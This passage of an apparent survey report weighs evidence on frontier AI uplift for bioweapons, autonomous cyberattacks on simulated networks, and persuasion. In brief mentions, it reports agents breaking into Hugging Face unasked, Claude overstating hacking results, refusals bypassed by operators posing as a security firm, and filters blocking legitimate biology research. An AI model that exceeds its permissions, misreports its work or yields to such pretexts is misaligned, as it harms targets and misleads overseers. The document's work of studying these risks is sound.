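The effect was much smaller than anyone would have expected from written tests alone in 2025. *ABC-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark paper discussed below, cites Götting and colleagues (2025) as finding that models outperform human experts on difficult virology troubleshooting questions. Their test, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), has 279 questions, 172 of which need an image, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Experts average about 22%. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, scored 56%.

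Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The models could outscore virologists on this written test, but they gave people little help with lab work.

Part of the explanation is that text is a poor way to teach hands-on skills, such as keeping a culture free of contamination or recognizing healthy cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Participants with access to models considered them less useful by week eight than they had in week two, while those without access became more convinced that AI would have helped.

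How much a model helps also depends on who is asking. Experts write the VCT's questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which facts are relevant, and can't easily tell a good answer from a wrong one that sounds confident. Four in ten of the participants given models never uploaded a photograph of their work. However, those who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so heavier use alone would not have been enough.

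A mistake matters more in a laboratory than in a quiz, because it may mean ordering the wrong supplies, waiting for them, and throwing away a week's work. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

A comparison with computer-based work supports this explanation. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study in which novices did eight sets of biosecurity-related tasks on a computer. Those with a model were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The laboratory figure was much lower, at 1.4, but it measures completed tasks rather than accuracy, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

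Some of the failures in the laboratory came from the models' errors in knowledge and reasoning. In the DNA assembly task, the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. Newer models are likely to make fewer such errors, so the null result as a whole does not prove that manual skill is what matters.

### From novices to expert teams

Developers' own uplift studies mostly stop at the planning stage. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an early Anthropic study in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used the basic internet, another also used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined.

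Anthropic's studies have since moved towards trained scientists. Its June 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, with Fable sold to the public under stricter safeguards. Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, though it finds it hard to be fully confident that the model passes the threshold. OpenAI also sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule that out.

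The decision on CB-2 was much closer. The strongest evidence in favour came from an exercise in which teams planned how to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. Six biologists with PhDs, three of them plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, each worked with an expert in using language models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. The teams produced their plans in 16 hours. Independent graders estimated that the work would have taken between 40 and 95 working days without AI.

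If a model can make up for missing expertise in plant disease, it can presumably do so in more dangerous fields. Anthropic nonetheless concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the CB-2 threshold. In a separate trial, five teams of three people used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios, and graders found critical gaps in every plan. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It tended to propose elaborate designs over simple ones that were more likely to work, and it sometimes carried out a plan after identifying a flaw in it. Anthropic could not test whether the biological designs would work.

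Anthropic reached the same conclusion in later cards. The card for Mythos 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a repeat of the rice exercise with two specialist and three generalist teams. This time the specialists did slightly better, though the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. With only five or six teams in each round, the reversal could easily be due to chance. No expert on Anthropic's panels has yet rated a model's help as equal to a world-leading specialist's.

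Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, again assigned CB-1 but not CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of a new exercise, in which a team with experts on viruses that infect bacteria wrote the best report. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but 13 of the 16 participants in the exercise thought they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model.

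A "no" on CB-2 means only that a model was judged unable to replace a rare specialist. Such a model can still make an expert team more dangerous. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 would probably speed up a well-resourced team working on a new weapon and materially raise its chances of success. It also thinks a determined state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model without its safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

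The wording of the CB-2 threshold has also changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, used to describe CB-2 as assisting moderately resourced teams backed by experts. A model now has to replace world-leading expertise to meet the threshold. Anthropic calls this a clarification rather than a change of substance. That may be right, but assistance seems an easier standard to meet than replacement, so under the older description it would have been harder to conclude that Mythos 5 was below the threshold.

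Outside reviewers have concerns about the method. MCNAIR, which reviewed the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that the decision depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which are kept small because they are expensive. When three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero out of four. thezvi agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below CB-2, but asks what result would have put it above, and doubts that this approach would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

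There is already some evidence of danger from trained people. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support weapons development. Their intentions are unclear, since much of the same research has peaceful uses. This overlap also means that filters can block legitimate research. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model, and researchers can apply for access to Mythos.

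### Will the physical obstacles hold?

One view is that a better model won't help much, because the hard part of making a weapon is the physical work. The trial in Cambridge supports this, since about 94% of participants failed to complete the core sequence even though the organisers provided the laboratory, the supplies and eight weeks of paid time. In tests on paper for Anthropic, experts similarly found that Mythos 5 underestimated how failures at the bench accumulate over a long project and could not solve the problems of scale in its chemical plans.

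The opposing view is that these obstacles are mostly a lack of skill, which a good enough tutor can teach. Cell culture is the best example. Hong and colleagues expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor at the bench, but more than half of the novices who had only the internet succeeded. The models seemed to help with this task more than with any other, so the models of 2025 may already have been teaching it a little.

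GPT-8 would be a far better tutor. It could presumably watch through a camera, notice that the cells look unhealthy before the novice does, and raise questions the novice did not know to ask. Hong and colleagues think augmented reality might help in this way, and they warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for newer models. They also found that the models' mistakes about DNA had held people back. A stronger model would make these mistakes less often.

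Automation could remove the need for some of these skills. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on tasks that combine biology with software, and the leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a real laboratory, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, now an old model, wrote a protocol and ran it on a liquid-handling robot, which assembled DNA. This shows that a model can get a physical result without a skilled person handling the liquid, although DNA assembly is one routine step and far short of the full cycle in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

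A model that cannot improve itself can still get better at such work during a project. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to design RNA sequences that would score well on a measurement the model knew only from examples. In one version of the test, the model also received reports on eight earlier attempts with their scores, and most of its results improved. That version also raised the time limit from two hours to 24, which may explain some of the gain. Still, a GPT-8 with fixed weights could use the result of each experiment to choose the next one, and a robotic laboratory would give it many results.

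The skill barrier therefore looks like the weakest of the physical obstacles, and it would be unwise to rely on it against a model one or two generations ahead. Materials and equipment are a stronger barrier, because even perfect instructions don't give an attacker a licence, a supplier or a robot. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders, and companies that rent out automated laboratories could check what their machines are making. On Anthropic's test of whether a model can design DNA that gets past such screening and still works, Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen in ten, but Anthropic plans to retire the test because it doubts that the scores are good evidence of whether the designs would work. Order screening and laboratory checks also protect people only if sellers apply them everywhere, and they do little against a state that owns its own laboratories.

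The physical obstacles look strongest for nuclear weapons, which require fissile material. OpenAI notes that researchers cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It keeps nuclear and radiological threats in a research category, below the capabilities it tracks most closely. A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so it requires much less engineering than a nuclear weapon but would usually do much less damage. GPT-8 could still help a state that already has a nuclear programme, or help someone hide one, but public tests provide almost no evidence of how much it would help.

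### What would show that GPT-8 had changed the picture

Another record score on the VCT would not be very informative. Mythos 5 already scores about two and a half times the expert average, and Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as its predecessor. In a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) instead call for more studies of how much models help would-be attackers, together with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk.

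Repeating the Cambridge trial with GPT-8 would be the most useful test of how much the model helps novices. If a third of the people with the model completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of those without it, the effect would be obvious even with 77 people in each group. This fivefold improvement would mean that the need for hands-on skill no longer protects against beginners as it did in 2025. Detecting a doubling would take roughly 300 people in each group. The trial would be more convincing if participants also had to find their own harmless materials and carry one project from start to finish.

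A test of how much GPT-8 helps experts has to include experiments. Teams of generalists using GPT-8 would need to match leading specialists on several unfamiliar but harmless problems, with enough teams to rule out luck. Their designs would also have to work when an independent laboratory built them. So far Anthropic has only weaker evidence, that generalists can write plans about as good as the specialists'.

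The most alarming result would come from a test in which GPT-8 ran laboratory machines itself, with no novice or expert doing the work. Engineers would connect it to the machines and give it a goal, such as making a harmless virus with some new property. If it repeatedly made a working product without anyone stepping in to fix a failed run, most of the reasons for trusting physical obstacles to keep people from making weapons would be gone. The remaining safeguard would be control over who can buy the materials and use the machines.

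## Cyberattacks

Cyberattackers face few of the physical obstacles that hold back weapon-makers. Evidence of what a model can do is also more direct, because testers can build a network and test whether the model can break into it.

### The skills behind an attack

A serious attack often starts with a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never allowed. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

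After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to turn it into an exploit, which is a working attack. This takes detailed knowledge, and many flaws do little more than crash a program. The exploit may then give access only to an unimportant computer, such as a receptionist's laptop. To reach anything valuable, the attacker has to work out what else is on the network, collect passwords and move from machine to machine, sometimes over dozens of steps.

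The ability to carry out cyberattacks at scale is different from hacking skill. A gang of five hackers can attack only a few companies at a time, however talented they are. A model that could perform every step of an attack without a person would remove that limit.

A model can be good at some parts of a cyberattack and weak at others. The security firm XBOW tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave to only about 50 companies. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, XBOW rated the model good to excellent at detecting flaws but mediocre at judging whether a command is safe to run. A hacker with that weakness could easily be detected.

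### Where OpenAI draws its lines

OpenAI sorts cyber abilities into three tiers in its Frontier Governance Framework. Tier 3 has the same wording as the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework, and Tier 2 is very close to the High level.

| Level | What the model can do | What separates it from the level below |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Offers help no better than public resources, or gives material technical help to attacks that use known methods | |
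| Tier 2 (High) | Removes bottlenecks that keep small groups from expanding their operations, by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | The model does the skilled work itself |
| Tier 3 (Critical) | With tools, finds zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems and builds working exploits without human intervention; or devises and carries out new kinds of complete attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | The targets are well protected, and nobody guides the model |

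A Tier 1 model can explain a technique or repair a gang's code, but the gang still needs roughly as many skilled people for each victim as before. A Tier 2 model does enough of the skilled work that a small gang can attack as often as a large one used to.

The line between Tier 2 and Tier 3 is less clear. Both tiers cover complete attacks, and OpenAI's examples for Tier 2 already include some technical originality. The tiers differ mainly in how well protected the target is. The owner of a hardened system has closed unnecessary access points, installed the latest fixes and added layers of protection. The definition does not specify how much hardening is enough, or whether a hardened system must have a team watching for intruders.

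A model needs to meet only one of the two conditions to be rated Critical, so one that finds zero-days in web browsers could qualify even if it has never moved through a company's network. The conditions don't cover how much an attack costs, how many attacks the model can run at once, or whether anyone would notice them.

### Simulated company networks

AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks without help, to test the later stages of an attack. Its range "The Last Ones" is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

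AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish a 32-step cyberattack test, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the test in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

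With ten attempts each, luck could explain the rise from three to six. But the newer version also finished the "Cooling Tower" range in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that range as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The older version got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range and never reached the industrial equipment.

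AISI also gives models shorter tasks that each test a particular skill, and estimates how long an expert would need for each. From the results it calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which multiplies the length by almost six in a year.

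Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, partly because the test had become too easy. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process.

The ranges were easier to attack than most real networks in some important ways. The model started with access to the network, so it did not have to break in. There were no defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded from the April results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had given it access.

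### How Astra became Critical

In August 2026, while still testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that this assessment was preliminary, but that the company tightened its security anyway. OpenAI introduced isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the weights. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new rules, and set up monitors that read the model's reasoning and could alert the security team.

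On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during it. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

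This evidence is mostly about finding and exploiting flaws, the first of the two conditions for Critical. It is unclear from OpenAI's announcement how much the experts steered the model.

The security company Irregular, an outside tester, runs models against real phones, databases and networks, each set up the same way every time, a method described in its *FrontierCyber*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited high-impact flaws across a range of targets but had no success against fully hardened ones. OpenAI and Irregular can both be right if "hardened" and "fully hardened" are different standards, but this uncertainty is a problem for a threshold that depends so heavily on the word "hardened".

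The rating affected who could use the model and for what. OpenAI planned to make Astra generally available soon, but it limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to include defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It trained the ordinary version to refuse more often. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Because Astra didn't refuse every request, OpenAI also relies on filters, monitoring and stricter rules for accounts it considers risky. It admits that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

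OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. It also delayed its largest training run for later versions of Astra until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place.

### A harder network, still without defenders

AISI published better evidence on the second condition in December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with the security company SpecterOps and deliberately planted no route to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language news report *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

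GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research systems in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its completed attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never did. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

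The models received only a goal. When blocked, they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). This is close to what OpenAI means by devising new strategies from a high-level goal. Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) reports that the researchers thought their findings supported the Critical rating for both models.

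Still, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and Zero Energy was easier than it sounds. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, though they had no password, so the test is little evidence of whether they could break in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' stronger protections because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. Most importantly, the only defender was automated software, with no person there to notice an intruder and disconnect a machine.

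Other conditions worked against the models. AISI says better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the results, which it calls "a floor, not a ceiling" in a post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Twelve successes in twelve attempts is also strong evidence of reliability on this one network. If the true success rate were below about 78%, such a streak would happen less than 5% of the time.

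Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own. He does not take the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks. A company with old software and no night shift might well be an easier target.

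### A spying campaign run mostly by a model

People were using models for real intrusions well before any model reached Critical. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to spy on roughly thirty organisations. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, describes this as a shift from AI helping hackers to AI doing the hacking.

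Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work in the attacks, while people chose the targets and approved a few important decisions. The operators got around Claude's refusals by pretending to be a security company conducting legitimate tests. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude's reports also overstated its results, sometimes listing passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check them.

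These figures come from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in how the story came across. If they are roughly right, the campaign fits Tier 2 better than Tier 3. The hackers mostly used ordinary, publicly available tools, and Claude gave them extra labour. This let them run a much larger spying operation than their staff could have handled alone, and it didn't require a model that could get past a hardened target's defences.

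More cases have followed. Booz Allen mentions reports that suspected Chinese hackers used autonomous systems against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August 2026. The Jakarta Post reports separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These cases are evidence that attackers use models, but "AI-assisted" can cover anything from a well-written email to a complete intrusion, so it is unclear how much the models helped.

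### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders can use the same models, and they have some advantages over attackers. A system's owner can read its source code and test it while it runs without having to hide, and both help in finding flaws. In XBOW's tests, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it also had the source code. Losing access to the running system hurt its performance more than losing the code.

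Early access adds to this advantage. Logan Graham of Anthropic says companies in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders Mythos Preview, found many thousands of serious flaws within weeks, sometimes double what they would normally find in a year. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the British government has used frontier models in two pilot schemes to find and fix more than 1,000 flaws in its own systems. One patch permanently removes a flaw for every customer who installs it. If models eventually find most serious flaws before a product goes on sale, attackers will have far fewer to exploit.

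The optimistic case assumes that people fix the flaws that models find. In Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, Kevin Marriott of the security company Immersive asks whether organisations will deal with the findings or let them "disappear into the abyss". Suppose a company's model finds 400 flaws a month and its engineers can repair 100. After a year the company has 3,600 known but unrepaired flaws, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

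Attackers also learn that a flaw exists when a patch is released. They can compare the old and new versions of the software, and Astra's results on ExploitBench suggest that a model can often turn the differences into a working exploit. This puts customers who have not installed the patch in more danger. Haigh therefore advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. This is hard for a hospital that has to test each update first, because a faulty patch could take its scanners out of service.

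Some machines will never get a patch. Energy companies still run equipment built before anyone planned to connect it to the internet, and ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* notes that older industrial systems may not support modern protections. The NCSC advises replacing such systems or taking them offline, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside. Replacing a power station's control system can take years, and while models improve, the old equipment remains exposed to attackers it was never built to resist.

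Attackers also need less skill than people might assume. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misused accounts, or attacks on remote services and public-facing applications. In November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. He blamed decades of "doing tech on the cheap" and said that AI had not invented new ways to attack, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. His remark about AI looks slightly dated, since the models in Zero Energy worked out techniques for themselves. This would make no difference to most victims, because an attacker who can search a million companies for old weaknesses has little need for a new technique.

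Defenders could use AI to respond to attacks as well as to look for flaws. The NCSC imagines agents that defend against threats in real time, which would at least match the attackers' speed. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout supports the idea but warns that in a hospital or a factory, the wrong automatic response could be as disruptive as the attack. Disconnecting an infected computer is usually very useful, but it could endanger a patient if the computer is controlling a ventilator.

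Haigh expects open-weight models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, so OpenAI's restrictions give defenders only months to prepare. Few organisations have been able to check their own networks with the strongest models. Large technology companies will probably benefit, while hospitals, local councils and water companies will probably be worse off for several years, even if software in general eventually becomes safer.

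### What a GPT-8 would add

Astra, a model already on sale, has reached the top of OpenAI's scale, so GPT-8 could not be rated higher. GPT-8 could still be much more dangerous than Astra, because the scale leaves out several important factors.

The most important capability is reliability against a defended target. Suppose an intrusion takes 32 steps, and each step has a 5% chance of alerting a security team that would stop it. The attacker gets through unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). If a more careful model lowers the risk to 1% per step, the figure rises to 72%. Real steps are not equally risky or independent, but small risks of detection still add up over a long attack.

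Models still seem to have plenty of room to improve at evasion, the skill of getting past detection. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network attack task and every task on finding and exploiting flaws, but it succeeded at evasion only 52% of the time, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A GPT-8 that scored 95% on evasion would be a bigger change than one that solved Zero Energy in half the time. The best evidence would come from a cyber range where skilled people with their own AI tools try to remove the model from the network.

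Speed can partly make up for poor stealth. Diario TI reports that Haigh thinks defenders could detect such attacks. Detection helps only if they react in time. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, long enough for staff to arrive at work and notice it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest would fit into a single night.

Attacks became cheaper as well as faster. The median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months later. This difference hardly matters to someone seeking a million-dollar ransom, but lower costs matter more when the victims are small. Suppose a dental practice would pay $2,000 to get its records back, and an attack has a 5% chance of working. The expected ransom is $100 per attempt, so an attack that costs $168 would lose money, while one that costs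 $20 would make money. At $20, millions of small businesses that were never worth a hacker's time would become profitable targets.

Open-weight models could bring prices down further. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length run on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices are for an attempt, whether or not it succeeds, and DeepSeek's model did not get nearly as far.

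The number of simultaneous attacks may matter even more than the cost. An attacker who uses a zero-day on one company at a time may soon be unable to use it, because the first victim to discover it can warn the software's maker, who then releases a fix. If copies of GPT-8 used it on 20,000 companies in the same night, the warning would come too late. With average losses of $10 million, the damage would be $200 billion, which is on the scale of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. This would be true even if no attack was more sophisticated than those on Zero Energy.

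The people who help victims recover would also be overwhelmed. The NCSC supported 337 incidents in the year to August 2026, about one a day, and 80 were nationally significant. A hospital that loses its computers today can call in specialists from across the country. If a thousand hospitals lost theirs at once, most would have to wait, and an outage that would normally last days could go on for weeks.

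## Persuasion and manipulation

Many computer break-ins start when someone hands over a password or opens a malicious file, so a hacker benefits from a model that is good at persuading people as well as working with software. Persuasion could also cause harm without hacking, for example by swinging an election or frightening patients away from a treatment.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

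*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people evidence and reasons that they can examine. Manipulation deliberately bypasses their ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is a form of manipulation that works by causing a false belief.

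Suppose a company uses a model to sell a sleeping pill. The model persuades a customer rationally if it shows her the trial results, including the side effects, and leaves the choice to her. It manipulates her if it exploits her fear of dementia and presses her to order before midnight. It deceives her if it falsely claims that her doctor recommends the pill.

### What the persuader wants

Most experiments measure whether a model can change one person's mind in a conversation, which rarely does serious harm by itself. To move public opinion, a persuader has to reach a large share of the public, compete with everyone on the other side and make the change last until people act on it. Getting a particular person to do a particular thing can require only a brief deception, such as convincing a technician for five minutes that an impostor is entitled to a password reset.

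Targeted requests probably matter most for sudden, severe harm, because one success can be enough. Suppose a model contacts 300 employees of an electricity company, and each has a 1% chance of giving it access. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one employee gives it access is about 95% (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Real attempts are not independent, since one suspicious employee can warn the rest. By contrast, a political campaign that changed the minds of 1% of voters would affect only very close elections. Changing public opinion could do more damage in the long run, for example by persuading a country to give up vaccination, but opponents would have years to respond.

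### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on 6,923 people that compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a model. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

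| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

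The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The debaters could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply, so a campaign worker with a folder of good answers might do better.

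At full speed, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense of whether a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were wrong. This blurs the line between rational persuasion and manipulation, because a stream of evidence looks like an appeal to reason even though hardly anyone can examine 37 claims in 14 minutes.

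In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Claude increased the average donation by 21.3 pence over the control group, and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The canvassers had to type, and they might do better face to face.

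### What makes a model persuasive

In an earlier and larger study of what makes models persuasive, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues. They estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only 1.6 points of persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different later training differed by 3.5 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Giving them information about the individual user added less than one point.

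Cheap models can also be persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 draft replies would change someone's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to about 9, level with or ahead of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. So GPT-8's size alone might not make it much more persuasive, but training it for persuasion could add more. A propagandist may be able to use a smaller model instead.

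The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making more claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal in conversations with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India about policy, investments or health supplements. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear and guilt, and another not to deceive anyone. On policy, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the first version's replies and 8.8% of the second's, but the two versions were about equally effective. The first version was more effective on some measures in finance and health.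 Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor way to predict how much a model will influence people.

None of this directly shows how well a model can get people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points. The fact-heavy approach that worked so well on opinions was the least effective of the eight tested, though it still added 16.2 points. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already agreed with the cause.

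A model's score on changing opinions may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it could persuade a technician to reset a password. Even the petition and donation experiments are weak evidence, because they made small, legitimate requests, while the technician has probably been trained to refuse illegitimate ones. Persuading people like the technician could do the most sudden harm, but these experiments cover it least.

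### How long it lasts, and whether anyone listens

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in their policy experiments, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. The 2025 study had found 36 to 42% of the effect left after one month, so most of the fading seems to happen within the first few weeks.

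There is little evidence about AI persuasion outside experiments. Political campaigns reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, but none of these studies measures the effect of those messages. Participants in all of the studies were volunteers, mostly paid, whereas a real voter can delete the message.

Getting people's attention is part of the cost of persuading them. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for ordinary campaigning, but finds that ordinary campaigning is much easier to expand. Even a very persuasive chatbot would change average opinion little if few people talked to it. Suppose a campaign texts every voter in a country and one in a hundred has a proper conversation with the chatbot. If each of those conversations had the full 12.9-point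 effect, average opinion would move by 0.13 points, and this shift would shrink to about 0.02 points after several months.

### Why developers disagree about a threshold

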